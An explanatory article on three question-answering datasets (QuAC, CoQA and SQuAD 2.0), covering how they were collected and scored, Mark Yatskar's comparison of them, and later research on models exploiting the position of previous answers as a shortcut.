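# The QuAC dataset and Mark Yatskar's comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC

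## How QuAC, CoQA and SQuAD 2.0 were made

QuAC (Question Answering in Context) is a dataset of 13,594 English conversations in which one crowd worker asks another about a section of a Wikipedia article that only the second worker can see. Researchers use it to train and test programs that answer questions from a text. *QuAC* (Choi, He et al., 2018) introduced the dataset, and four of the paper's eight authors (Eunsol Choi, He He, Mohit Iyyer and Mark Yatskar) share first authorship. Yatskar then compared QuAC with two other 2018 datasets, CoQA and SQuAD 2.0, in *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC* (2019), which he wrote alone.

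All three datasets came after the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) and try to fix something about it. For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) collected 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. A worker read a paragraph, wrote up to five questions about it, and highlighted the answer to each in that paragraph. So every answer was a span, an unbroken stretch of words from the passage (the text a model must search for answers). Other workers also answered the questions set aside for evaluation, so that each had at least three reference answers, which are human answers used to judge a model's.

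By January 2018, two models had slightly outscored people on this benchmark. Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018) reported exact-match scores (the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer) of 82.44 for Alibaba's model, 82.650 for Microsoft's and 82.304 for people. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) point out in *Know What You Don't Know* that the human figure was probably too low, because it came from scoring a single person. They also judged such systems to be still far from really understanding language.

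One reason for doubt was that SQuAD's workers could see the answer when they wrote each question. The interface prompted them to use their own words and blocked copy-and-paste, but people tend to reuse the words of a sentence they are looking at, which lets a model answer many questions by matching words. The other reason was that every question had an answer, so a model only had to pick the span that looked most related to the question and never had to check whether the passage answered it. This led to interest in unanswerable questions, which the passage does not answer and for which the right response is "no answer".

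### Word-level F1

Exact match is a harsh measure for answers longer than a name or a date, so all three datasets rely mainly on word-level F1, which gives partial credit. Precision is the share of words in the model's answer that appear in the reference answer. Recall is the share of words in the reference answer that appear in the model's answer. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is low unless both are high, so a model that copies the whole passage gets a low F1 despite perfect recall.

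In a QuAC conversation about Daffy Duck, the first question is about the character's origin, and the reference answer is "first appeared in Porky's Duck Hunt". Suppose a model answers "Porky's Duck Hunt". QuAC's F1, as Choi and colleagues describe it, ignores stopwords (very common words such as "in"), so the reference answer has five words and the model's has three, all of which match. Precision is 3/3 = 1, recall is 3/5 = 0.6, and F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.6 / 1.6 = 0.75. The model's answer loses a quarter of the credit, although most people would accept it.

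SQuAD 2.0 and CoQA use a slightly different rule. The *squad* page in the documentation for AllenNLP, a software library for language research, lists the official SQuAD 2.0 scoring functions, which strip out only articles and punctuation. CoQA's scoring does the same. Under that rule, the word "in" counts, so recall drops to 3/6 and the same answer gets 0.67. F1 scores on QuAC and CoQA are therefore not quite comparable, even apart from any difference in difficulty.

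Two conventions complete the definition. Where a question has several reference answers, the model gets credit for the one it matches best. And on an unanswerable question, "no answer" earns 1 and anything else earns 0. (Papers usually multiply all this by 100.)

### How QuAC's workers talked to each other

Choi and colleagues paired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. One worker played the student and the other the teacher. Both saw the title of a section, such as "Origin & History", and the first paragraph of its article. Only the teacher saw the text of the section, which is the passage. The student had to learn as much as possible about the passage by asking questions.

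The student typed a question freely. The teacher could not type back, and had to select a span of at most 30 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks). The cap kept teachers from handing over the whole passage at once. Along with the span the teacher sent a few marks:

- whether the answer amounted to "yes", "no" or neither;
- whether the passage held an answer at all;
- whether the student should, could or should not follow up on this line of questioning.

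The third of these was the teacher's only way to steer the student, who could not see the text, towards its interesting parts.

After learning of Daffy's first appearance, the student asked what he was like in that episode ("assertive, unrestrained, combative"), then whether he was the star (no), then who was. The teacher marked the last question "no answer" because a teacher may answer only from the section, even though the cartoon's title strongly hints at the answer. A reader also can't tell what "that episode" refers to without the history, which is the earlier questions and answers in the same conversation.

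A conversation ended when the student had received twelve answers, when either partner quit, or when the student had asked more than two unanswerable questions. One of the conversations that Choi and colleagues print, about the invasion of Gaelic Ireland, ends at the third "no answer", although the student's questions are sensible. The limit can't have been applied strictly every time, because Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Question Answering in Context* reproduces a conversation about the baseball pitcher Satchel Paige in which the student asks two more questions after the third "no answer".

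Workers earned money for each completed turn, an average of 33 cents per question, and the rate rose as the conversation got longer. The researchers wanted long conversations and discarded any with fewer than three question-answer pairs. Together with the cut-off, the pay gave students a reason to prefer questions likely to have an answer.

Choi and colleagues tried to limit QuAC to articles about people, because early trials had shown that writing good questions about a person takes less background knowledge than writing them about most other subjects. They searched Wikipedia under keywords such as "culture", "geography" and "celebrity", kept articles with at least 100 incoming links, and used a database of entities to remove those that were not about a person. The filter missed at least one, on Gaelic Ireland. They acknowledge that this filtering tilts the data towards entertainers. A high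 score on QuAC is mostly evidence that a model can answer questions about biographies.

The researchers collected four more answers for each evaluation question. New workers went through an existing conversation and gave their own span for each question, then saw the original teacher's answer so that the next question would make sense to them. The Satchel Paige conversation shows why one reference answer would not be enough. The five reference answers to the question of what position he played include "Pitching", "fastball" and "Paige improved and matured as a pitcher with help from his teammates". The training questions have only the teacher's answer.

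QuAC has 98,407 questions, about seven per conversation, on 8,854 sections. The passage does not answer 20.2% of them, and 25.8% are yes/no questions. Answers average 14.6 tokens, compared with about three in SQuAD. Choi and colleagues labelled a random sample of 100 questions by hand, each from a different conversation. They counted 54% as non-factoid, meaning that a name, date or similar short fact would not answer them ("What was her childhood like?"). They also found that 86% depended on the passage or the conversation history to make sense, usually because "he" or "she" stood for the article's subject. With a sample of 100, the margin of error is about ten points either way for the first figure and seven for the second.

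### CoQA and SQuAD 2.0

CoQA (Reddy, Chen and Manning, 2018), from Stanford, also consists of conversations between two workers, but both could see the passage. To limit how much questioners reused its wording, the interface warned them whenever they typed a word from the passage and suggested that they find another. The answerer first highlighted a supporting span, which the interface copied into the answer box, and then edited it into a more natural answer. CoQA's answers are therefore abstractive (worded freely), while those in QuAC and SQuAD are extractive (spans of the passage). In one story, Jessica's granddaughter, daughter and son-in-law are coming for her birthday. When asked how many visitors Jessica expects, the answerer writes "Three", a word that does not appear in the supporting text.

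CoQA's passages come from seven kinds of source: children's stories, literature, school English exams, news, Wikipedia, Reddit and science texts. Reddy and colleagues used the last two only for testing, to see how models cope with unfamiliar material. The conversations average 15 questions, about twice as many as QuAC's, and the answers average 2.7 words. For the evaluation questions, three more workers tried to guess the original answer and saw it after each attempt. This raised human agreement by 5.4% in a pilot, but it also means that CoQA's human scores partly reflect practice at predicting one particular answerer. In around 12% of the data, all of it in the training set, one worker played both questioner and answerer. Workers could do this if no partner turned up within a minute.

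SQuAD 2.0 has no conversations. Rajpurkar and colleagues kept the answerable questions from the first SQuAD and added 53,775 that workers had deliberately made unanswerable. For each paragraph, a worker wrote up to five of these questions. Each question had to mention things that the paragraph mentions, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. The workers also saw the old answerable questions as models. They earned $10.50 an hour, with a suggested seven minutes per paragraph, so their pay, unlike that of QuAC's workers, did not depend on how any single question turned out.

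One of these paragraphs, on the history of wildlife protection, mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting and, right after it, the Bald Eagle Protection Act. A worker asked for the name of the 1937 treaty, which the paragraph doesn't give, intending the Act as a plausible wrong answer. When models or people wrongly answered an unanswerable question, about half the time they gave exactly the wrong answer its writer had in mind. The researchers checked by hand 100 questions labeled unanswerable and found that 7 were answerable.

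| | QuAC | CoQA | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the asker see the passage? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Form | Conversations, 7.2 questions on average | Conversations, 15.2 questions on average | Single questions |
| Passages | Wikipedia sections, mostly about people | Seven kinds of text | Wikipedia paragraphs |
| Answers | Spans, with the teacher's marks | Free text with a supporting span | Spans |
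| Questions | 98,407 | about 127,000 | 151,054 |
| Unanswerable | 20.2% | 1.3% | 36% overall, about half in the evaluation sets |
| Average answer | 14.6 tokens | 2.7 words | 3.2 words |

### Whether the asker can see the passage

The first difference in the table probably matters most. Yatskar notes that QuAC is the only one of the three datasets that hides the passage from the person asking. Several of the other differences seem to follow from that. *Learn to Resolve Conversational Dependency* (2021), a paper on training models for conversational questions, attributes both the kinds of question and the share of unanswerable ones to the hidden passage. It reports that an entity or noun phrase is enough to answer more than 60% of CoQA's questions, while about half of QuAC's need a longer or more open-ended answer.

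That comparison can't settle the matter alone, because QuAC and CoQA also differ in their sources, pay and answer format. But other datasets suggest the same conclusion. In the first SQuAD, where askers could see the text, only 2.6% of questions were marked unanswerable by at least one of the extra workers. Rajpurkar and colleagues put the figure at 9.5% for NewsQA, an earlier dataset whose workers wrote questions from a summary of a news article. So hiding the text does seem to produce unanswerable questions, though how many depends on the rest of the set-up.

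One reason to show questioners the passage is that they notice wrong answers immediately. Reddy and colleagues credit this for CoQA's high human agreement of 88.8 F1, compared with about 75 for QuAC. I expect much of that gap comes from answer length instead, since two people who agree on the facts can easily choose different 15-word spans.

SQuAD 2.0 has many unanswerable questions, but only because the researchers told workers, who could see the whole paragraph, to write them. The worker who asked for the name of the 1937 treaty already knew that the paragraph didn't give it, whereas the QuAC student who asked who starred in *Porky's Duck Hunt* wanted to know the answer.

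## What Yatskar found when he compared the three datasets

Yatskar took 50 random passages from each dataset's development set, the part researchers use to check a model while building it. He read the questions on those passages, roughly 300 to 700 per dataset, and labelled them for three features that the first SQuAD lacked: unanswerable questions, conversation and abstractive answers. He then trained the same kind of model on all three datasets to see how much carried over from one to another.

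Yatskar helped create QuAC, so he was not a neutral judge, although two of CoQA's creators helped him with the tests on their dataset. He did the labelling himself and gives no figure for how often a second reader would have agreed with him. The samples are also small, so only the large differences mean much. QuAC's sample contained only 73 unanswerable questions, which gives its percentages a margin of error of up to ten points either way.

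### Five types of unanswerable question

Yatskar sorted the questions labelled unanswerable into five types, and set aside those that turned out to have an answer.

| Type | What is wrong | Example | SQuAD 2.0 | QuAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity salad | The question strings together names from the passage, or invented ones, and makes no sense | "What infinite hierarchy implies that the graph isomorphism problem is NQ-complete?" | 21.3% | 5.5% |
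| False premise | The question assumes something that the passage contradicts | "When is the correlation positive?", when the passage calls it strictly negative | 21.3% | 0% |
| Topic error | The question is about something that the passage mentions but does not focus on | A question about earthquakes in California, when the article is about Southern California | 13.5% | 16.4% |
| Missing information | The passage could easily have contained the answer but doesn't | "What is the record high in January?", for an article on temperature extremes | 16.1% | 71.2% |
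| Content negation | The question asks for the opposite of something in the passage | "Who didn't cause the dissolution of the Holy Roman Empire?" | 16.1% | 0% |
| (Answerable after all) | The label is wrong | | 10.9% | 6.8% |

Most of QuAC's unanswerable questions are sensible ones that the passage doesn't answer, as one would expect from students who couldn't see it. SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions are much more mixed, and over 40% are entity salad or rest on false premises. Yatskar thinks people would be unlikely to ask some of these without already knowing a lot about the passage. He compares them to tests of textual entailment, in which a program judges whether one sentence follows from another. He considers the two datasets complementary because SQuAD 2.0 mostly simulates confused questioners, while QuAC mostly covers missing information.

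Rajpurkar and colleagues had sorted 100 of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions differently, by how each question departs from the paragraph. Workers had swapped a name, number or date in 21% of them and used an antonym in 20%. The group closest to missing information made up 24%. One question in that group asks who discovered the plague bacterium, when the paragraph says only that a variant of it caused the Black Death. Both counts therefore put plain missing information at a quarter or less of the unanswerable questions.

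A model that correctly answers a question wrongly labelled unanswerable gets zero for it. Half of SQuAD 2.0's development questions are labelled unanswerable. If 10.9% of those labels are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would lose about five points on SQuAD 2.0, compared with one or two on QuAC. CoQA's sample had only five questions labelled unanswerable. Two of them had answers, and the other three were cases of missing information.

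Language models still have trouble with questions like these. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0. Many models answered questions they should have declined because of false premises or missing information, and larger models did little better. Two reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, declined 24% less often than the ordinary models they were built on. *AbstentionBench* classes all of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions as lacking context, although by Yatskar's count most have some other fault. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in other open reasoning models, and reduced it by penalising models for continuing to reason after they had noticed that information was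 missing. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gave eight frontier models multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. When the right answer was on the list, abstention ranged from 0% to 63%, and removing that answer raised it by only five points on average. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (Sinha and McDonald, 2026) came closest to QuAC's set-up, because doctors had written the questions without seeing the reports. The 13 models tested wrongly answered between 11.7% and 26.0% of the unanswerable questions, even though most of them had similar F1 scores.

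### Changing the subject

For the second feature, Yatskar labelled 302 QuAC questions and 722 CoQA questions by how each one relates to the conversation so far. In a drill-down, the questioner asks for more about the current topic. For example, after hearing the Sherpas' name for Mount Everest, someone asks whether the mountain is holy to them. In a topic shift, the questioner moves on to something else. (Yatskar's printed definition of a topic shift is "a question about something previously discussed", which seems to be a slip. In his example, someone asks how a character tries to take over and later asks where "they" live.)

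Topic shifts made up 35.4% of the QuAC questions and 21.6% of the CoQA questions, while drill-downs made up 55.3% and 72.0%. Both gaps are too large to be sampling error, and hiding the passage from QuAC's students probably explains part of them. The students don't know which topics have more material, and may have to give up on one after a "no answer". In the QuAC conversation about the invasion of Gaelic Ireland, the student asked whether invasions were common and got no answer. The student then asked whether the article had any other interesting aspects, and the teacher told them about a papal decree of 1155. Choi and colleagues note that students often asked for other interesting aspects when their questions went unanswered.

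*Learn to Resolve Conversational Dependency* also reports that "anything else?" questions are less common in CoQA than in QuAC. They made up about 3% of 106 CoQA questions labelled by hand, compared with 11% in QuAC. But the 11% comes from the QuAC paper, so only the CoQA figure is independent of Yatskar, and it amounts to three questions.

Yatskar also found that CoQA's conversations cover 63.3% of the sentences in a passage, while QuAC's cover 28.4%. This is weaker evidence about how the questioners behaved, because CoQA's conversations would cover more of the text even if both groups of questioners had behaved the same way. CoQA's conversations have twice as many questions, on shorter passages (271 words on average, against around 400).

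Some things people do in conversation are rare in both CoQA and QuAC. Only 2.9% of CoQA's questions and 5.6% of QuAC's return to an earlier topic, and 3% or less in each dataset are about the meaning of a term. Yatskar found no CoQA question that rephrased an earlier one, and only about two in QuAC. A good score on either dataset is therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles a user who has to rephrase a question.

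### How much free wording matters in CoQA

CoQA's answers are free text. Yatskar calculated the best score that a model could get on his sample by only copying spans from the passage or choosing the label "yes", "no" or "unknown". For each question, he used CoQA's scoring program to find the span with the highest F1 against the human answer. He counted human answers that exactly matched one of the three labels as fully correct. The average was 97.8 F1, so a perfect model of this kind would lose only about two points by being unable to write free text.

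One of his examples shows why the loss is so small. When asked about France's economy in the late 2000s, the answerer wrote "it entered the recession". The best span is "entered the recession". CoQA's scoring ignores "the", so the span contains two of the answer's three remaining words, which gives a precision of 1, a recall of 2/3 and an F1 of 0.8.

Most departures from the text were of this kind. In Yatskar's sample, 21.4% of CoQA's answers were "yes" or "no", about the same as in QuAC. Another 3.2% had an added pronoun, like the "it" above, and 4.2% had some other small change for fluency, such as an added preposition. Copying is a serious problem only for answers that give a count (1.3%) or pick one of the options in the question (0.6%).

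Reddy and colleagues had found much the same in their own data. A third of CoQA's answers don't match any span, but when they examined such answers in 100 conversations, 79% were "yes" or "no". Another 14% were edits for fluency, and more than two thirds of those changed a single word.

This is largely because CoQA's workers began each answer by copying a span. It also means that CoQA is a poor test of whether a model can answer in its own words. Yatskar concludes that, apart from yes/no questions, none of the three datasets tests this much.

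### BiDAF++ on CoQA

If copying is nearly enough, a model built for QuAC should also do well on CoQA. Yatskar tried this with BiDAF++, the neural network that Choi and colleagues had used as QuAC's main baseline. It works roughly as follows:

1. It turns each word of the question and the passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The embeddings come partly from ELMo, a language model that gives the same word different numbers in different sentences.
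2. It compares the words of the passage with those of the question, and then with one another.
3. For each position in the passage, it estimates how likely the answer is to start there and how likely it is to end there, and it uses these estimates to choose a span. An extra "no answer" symbol at the end of the passage lets it decline.
4. A separate classifier decides whether the answer amounts to "yes", "no" or neither.

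To handle conversations, Choi and colleagues marked the previous answers in the passage and added the turn number to the question's embedding.

Yatskar adapted the model to CoQA with few changes. When the human answer was free text, he trained the model to pick the span with the highest F1 against that answer. When the answer was "yes" or "no", he trained it to pick the whole supporting span and to classify the question as "yes" or "no". At test time, the model returned "yes" or "no" instead of the span if it had classified the question that way.

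BiDAF++ scored 67.8 F1 on CoQA's test set, compared with 65.1 for the best abstractive system from Reddy and colleagues. In that system, a network called DrQA picks out the supporting text and a second network rewrites it as an answer. BiDAF++ also did better on the unfamiliar Reddit and science passages (63.8 against 60.4).

These scores don't show that copying works better than rewriting, because Yatskar changed several things at once. BiDAF++ differs from DrQA in its basic design and in how it represents the history, and it also uses ELMo embeddings. ELMo alone could account for the 2.7-point lead. When Rajpurkar and colleagues added it to a closely related model, F1 rose by 2.8 to 4.8 points across their tests.

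Reddy and colleagues ran a fairer comparison, which Yatskar doesn't include in his results tables. They kept DrQA as the base and added the words "yes" and "no" to the end of each passage, so the model could pick them like any other span. This version scored 65.4, about the same as the 65.1 from the system that rewrites. Plain DrQA scored only 52.6, so most of its trouble came from yes/no questions.

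The two systems have equal averages but differ on some types of question. On counting questions, the copying version scored 8.8 F1 and the rewriting system scored 24.8. On questions that offer a choice, they scored 0 and 46.4. CoQA has too few of these questions for them to affect the overall result.

### Moving models between datasets

Yatskar then took models trained on one dataset and tested them on another, both directly and after fine-tuning (further training) on the target dataset. All scores are F1 on the target's development set.

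| Target | Trained on target only | Other dataset | Trained on other dataset only | Other dataset, then fine-tuned on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC | 60.6 | SQuAD 2.0 | 34.3 | 62.6 |
| QuAC | 60.6 | CoQA | 31.2 | 63.3 |
| CoQA | 67.6 | SQuAD 2.0 | 41.4 | 69.2 |
| CoQA | 67.6 | QuAC | 29.1 | 68.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 70.5 | CoQA | 38.1 | 72.5 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 70.5 | QuAC | 25.4 | 69.5 |

The directly transferred models often did worse than very simple strategies. A program that always responded "no answer" would score about 50 on SQuAD 2.0, because half of the development questions are unanswerable. Both transferred models scored lower. On QuAC, a rule that uses only the position of the previous answer scores 31.8. The model trained on CoQA scored slightly lower, and the one trained on SQuAD 2.0 beat the rule by 2.5 points. Yatskar concludes that his experiments do not support direct transfer.

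However, these scores may understate how well the models found the right part of the text, because QuAC's answers are much longer than those in the other two datasets. If a model trained on QuAC picks a 15-word span that contains the correct three-word answer, recall is 1 but precision is only 3/15, so F1 is 0.33. A model trained on short answers has the reverse problem on QuAC. This may be why the two best direct transfers are between CoQA and SQuAD 2.0.

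Unanswerable questions probably distort the results too. Almost all of CoQA's questions have an answer, so a model trained on it gets little training in declining to answer. If it never declined on SQuAD 2.0, it would score zero on the unanswerable half of the questions, and its overall 38.1 would mean a respectable 76 F1 or so on the other half. Yatskar doesn't report the two halves separately, so there is no way to check this.

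Fine-tuning gave better results. For each target dataset, starting with a model trained on the more helpful of the other two raised F1, by 2.1 points on average. Of the six pairs, only QuAC to SQuAD 2.0 did not improve, with F1 falling from 70.5 to 69.5. Yatskar doesn't explain the drop. It could be chance, since he gives only one score for each setting.

Yatskar calls the improvements significant but reports no statistical test, and he describes the experiments as exploratory. His method was deliberately simple. To prepare a model for conversations, for example, he put SQuAD 2.0's separate questions in random order and treated them as a conversation. A more careful method might have gained more, but 2.1 points is not much compared with the effect of ordinary tuning. Yatskar's BiDAF++ scored 70.5 on SQuAD 2.0 without help from another dataset, while Rajpurkar and colleagues' implementation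 of the same model scored 67.6. Yatskar thinks better settings probably explain that 2.9-point difference.

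## What models learned from QuAC's conversations

Many of QuAC's questions refer back to earlier questions or answers, and models score better when they have this history. Later experiments showed that much of the improvement came from a simpler clue, the location of the previous answer in the passage, so a better score doesn't necessarily show that a model is following the conversation.

### Where the next answer lies

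Choi and colleagues noticed the pattern when they built QuAC. They divided each passage into twelve equal chunks and recorded which chunk each answer came from. Although students couldn't see the passage, early answers mostly came from its beginning and later ones from its end. Each answer was most often in the same chunk as the one before or in a neighbouring chunk.

They then tested how well this pattern alone could predict answers. From the training data, they built a transition matrix, a table of how often an answer in each chunk came after an answer in each other chunk, with an extra entry for "no answer". To guess an answer, they looked up the chunk of the last answer and returned the one likely to come next, without using the question. This rule scored 31.8 F1 on the development set, compared with 15.7 for picking a random sentence and 22.7 for always responding "no answer". When the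 researchers also marked which questions were unanswerable, it scored 43.0. Those questions account for 22.7 of the 43.0 points, so the rule got only about 26 F1 on the rest. Choi and colleagues concluded that the location of previous answers is not enough to solve QuAC.

The rule is too crude to show how useful position could be to a model that also reads the text. Chunks in the development set average about 37 tokens, and reference answers average about 12. If the rule returns whole chunks, as its description suggests, it would score only about 50 F1 on answerable questions even if it always picked the right chunk.

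Without any conversation history, BiDAF++ scored 50.2 F1 on the test set. Marking the previous answer in the passage and adding the turn number to the question raised this to 59.0. Marking the last two answers gave 60.1, and marking three gave 59.5. Putting the earlier questions in front of the current one gave no gain in early trials.

Marking an earlier answer in the passage gives a model both the teacher's words and their location. Choi and colleagues suspected that the location mattered. Their model with history matched human F1 six percentage points more often when the teacher had encouraged a follow-up question than when the teacher had advised against one. The model without history showed no such difference.

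### Hiding the text of earlier answers

FlowQA, a model designed for conversations, keeps the internal representations of the passage that it computed for earlier questions and uses them to process the current question. Like BiDAF++, it also marks earlier answers in the passage. *FlowQA* (Huang, Choi and Yih, 2018) reports that marking one earlier answer raised F1 from 59.0 to 64.2 on QuAC, but only from 75.0 to 76.2 on CoQA.

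They suggested an innocent reason for the difference, which is that the marks show the model what the student has just read. QuAC's open-ended questions often have several valid answers, and the meaning of a follow-up question can depend on which one the teacher chose.

In *An Empirical Study of Content Understanding in Conversational Question Answering*, Chiang, Ye and Chen (2020) tested whether models needed that information. They trained FlowQA and a version of BERT, a widely used pre-trained language model, with different parts of the history removed. In one setting, they dropped the earlier questions and blanked out the earlier answers in the passage, so the model had the positions of those answers but not their text. The table gives F1 on the development sets, averaged over three training runs.

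| History available in training and testing | FlowQA on QuAC | BERT on QuAC | FlowQA on CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 64.4 | 63.6 | 76.9 |
| Only the positions of earlier answers | 62.4 | 62.2 | 71.5 |
| History without position marks | 59.3 | 58.0 | 76.8 |
| None | 54.1 | 55.3 | 63.4 |

On QuAC, the full conversation history raised FlowQA's score by 10.3 points, and the positions of earlier answers alone raised it by 8.3. For BERT, the gains were 8.3 and 6.9 points. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that marking earlier answers helps mainly by showing the model what the student has read, because the models did nearly as well without the text of those answers.

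The score of 62.4 may slightly overstate how much position helps. A model with a blanked-out answer can still read the surrounding sentences, which often show what the conversation was about. Chiang and colleagues are probably right that a model can't reconstruct a missing answer as long as a sentence, but it may only need to know the topic.

On CoQA, by contrast, FlowQA kept nearly all of the 13.5 points it gained from history when the history had no position marks. Positions alone recovered 8.1 of those points, so they are a useful clue on CoQA too, but FlowQA doesn't depend on them.

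### The repeat attack

These results show what a model can learn from positions. Chiang and colleagues changed the passages at test time to find out what models with the full history had actually learned. Their "repeat attack" inserts a second copy of each answer sentence right after the original. The passage still contains the same information, but consecutive answers are further apart.

One of their examples is about the actor Gary Oldman. The student asks about his comeback role, and the teacher selects a sentence about his playing Sirius Black in the Harry Potter films. The student then asks whether the article has any other interesting aspects. The next sentence, about his role in *Batman Begins*, is the right answer, and both FlowQA and BERT chose it. The attack inserted a copy of the Harry Potter sentence between the two. Both models then chose the copy, which gave the student no new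 information, and F1 on that question fell from 0.83 to about 0.2.

Across the QuAC development set, the attack lowered FlowQA's score from 64.4 to 53.3 and BERT's from 63.6 to 55.3. Some of this drop might have nothing to do with position, since repeated sentences make an odd passage. The versions trained without position marks provide a check on this. They lost much less, with FlowQA falling from 59.3 to 56.9 and BERT from 58.0 to 56.5, and they scored higher under attack than the models with position marks.

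The attack lowered FlowQA's score by 14.6 points on questions asked right after the teacher had encouraged a follow-up, where understanding the conversation should matter most. On other questions, the score fell by 7.2 points.

Chiang and colleagues also took models trained with position marks and removed the marks at test time. FlowQA fell to 48.1 on QuAC, below the 54.1 it gets when trained with no history. On CoQA it barely changed, from 76.9 to 76.7. The drop to 48.1 is a poor measure of the marks' value, since FlowQA can reach 59.3 when trained without them. A passage with no marks also looks like the start of a conversation, so the model may have searched the wrong part of the text.

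Hiding the text of earlier answers at test time cut BERT's score to 52.6, and removing their positions cut it to 54.9. FlowQA, by contrast, still scored 60.5 with the text hidden. So BERT depended on the words of earlier answers, or at least did worse when given blanks that were absent from its training data.

CoQA scores are weak evidence that a model can connect information across a passage. When Chiang and colleagues shuffled the sentences of each CoQA passage, the score of a version of FlowQA without position marks fell only from 76.8 to 71.7. A model can apparently find most of CoQA's short answers within one sentence, without using the order of events in the story.

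### Why position helps so much on QuAC

Chiang and colleagues trace the shortcut to QuAC's design. They point first to the "anything else?" questions, which made up 11% of the sample that Choi and colleagues labelled. Articles tend to keep similar information together, so the next item of interest is often close to the last. This explanation is plausible and fits the Oldman example, but they didn't measure how far the answers to these questions are from the previous answers. These questions also can't easily explain the whole effect. Even if the attack had reduced FlowQA's F1 on all of them from about 64 to zero, its overall score would have fallen by about 7 points, but it fell by 11.

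A second part of the explanation is that nearly every QuAC article is about a single person. If "he" always means Gary Oldman, a model doesn't need the conversation history to tell who the question is about. In Choi and colleagues' sample, references to the article's subject were more common than references to something earlier in the conversation (61% against 44%). Chiang and colleagues add that the people and things under discussion seldom change from one sentence to the next, but they give no count.

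Chiang and colleagues also blame the pay, which rewarded long conversations with few unanswerable questions. They think this made students ask safe questions, which kept the answers close together. Nobody has tested this by collecting the same kind of conversations under different pay. Chiang and colleagues' data give some reason to doubt this explanation, because consecutive answers also tend to be close together in CoQA, where questioners could see the passage. People who ask about a text probably tend to move through it in small steps however they are paid.

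The measurements are much better supported than the explanation for them, and they don't contradict Choi and colleagues. The transition-matrix rule fails because it ignores the question and the passage. FlowQA with only positions still uses both, along with the position of the last answer, to locate the next one. A model therefore can't solve QuAC by position alone, but it can get most of the benefit of the history without using the content of earlier turns. This finding is about the models and the score, and a person may still need to follow the conversation to answer the questions.

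### The shortcut in later models

Stronger language models scored higher on QuAC, but it remained unclear what they used from the conversation history. *On the Robustness of Dialogue History Representation in Conversational Question Answering* (2022) compared ways of representing the history using the same underlying model, Longformer, which can process long texts. Without history, Longformer scored 60.4 on QuAC's development set, about the same as BiDAF++ with history. Adding the earlier questions and answers to the input raised the score to 65.8. The best existing method, which adds a learned signal to the words of each earlier answer to show which turn it came from, scored 69.8.

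The ranking changed when the researchers tested the same models, without further training, on CoQA and on DoQA, a set of conversations about online forum posts. Simply adding the history to the input improved on the model without history by an average of 11.4%, while the learned signal improved on it by only 4.6%. On DoQA's cooking questions, the learned signal did worse than the model without history.

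Knowing where the last answer was can evidently help a model on datasets other than QuAC, if the model doesn't rely on it too rigidly. The researchers also tried inserting plain text markers such as "<1>" around earlier answers, which scored 70.2 on QuAC and gave the best average improvement on the other datasets, 19.6%. They think the learned signal transfers badly because it adds parameters that fit too closely to the training data.

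Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Position Debiasing for Large Language Models*, found the shortcut in a model that writes its answers instead of selecting spans. They fine-tuned FlanT5-large on CANARD, a dataset of rewritten QuAC questions, and attributed 80% of the improvement to questions whose answers were close to the previous answer. They used ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words shared with the reference answer. Fine-tuning raised the score from 34.0 to 67.5 on test questions that fitted the position pattern, but only from 17.3 to 20.8 on the others.

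The second group was harder to begin with, so the shortcut doesn't explain the whole gap between 67.5 and 20.8. Choi and colleagues had found that people also agree less on an answer when it is far from the previous one. The difference between the two improvements (33.5 points and 3.5) is better evidence of the shortcut's effect.

### Training a model to ignore a known shortcut

Yatskar next worked on a general remedy for shortcuts like this. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) first train a simple model that can use only the known shortcut. They then freeze this bias-only model and train the main model in combination with it. At test time they use the main model alone.

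In the simplest version, called a product of experts, the two models' probabilities are multiplied. If the main model gives answer i the probability pᵢ and the bias-only model gives it bᵢ, the combined probability is

p̂ᵢ = pᵢbᵢ / (p₁b₁ + p₂b₂ + … + pₙbₙ)

Training adjusts only the main model, to make the combined prediction correct. Suppose someone applied this to QuAC, with a bias-only model that uses only the position of the last answer. The bias-only model might give the next sentence a probability of 0.8 and two other sentences 0.1 each. If one of those two is correct, and the main model gives it 0.6 and the other sentences 0.2 each, the combined probability of the correct answer is only 0.25. Training then pushes the main model to find stronger evidence for that answer in the text. If the next sentence is correct, the combined prediction is already nearly right, so training does little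 to teach the main model the shortcut.

The formula assumes that, once the correct answer is known, the shortcut and the rest of the evidence are independent. This often fails. The main model may, for example, be able to recognise questions on which the shortcut is unreliable, and learn to cancel out the bias-only model's prediction there. Clark and colleagues therefore proposed a variant called learned-mixin, in which the main model also learns how much to trust the bias-only model on each example x:

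p̂ᵢ ∝ pᵢ × bᵢ^g(x)

Here g(x) is a non-negative weight. When g(x) = 1, this is the product of experts, and when g(x) = 0, it ignores the bias-only model. Training could bypass the procedure by setting the weight near zero, so a further version adds a penalty to discourage this.

They tested these methods on a version of SQuAD in which each passage contains a misleading sentence written to resemble the question. The bias-only model chose sentences by how many distinctive words they shared with the question. Ordinary training scored 42.5 F1, the product of experts 47.2, and learned-mixin with the penalty 51.8. Without the penalty, learned-mixin scored 42.3, no better than ordinary training, because the weight did fall close to zero.

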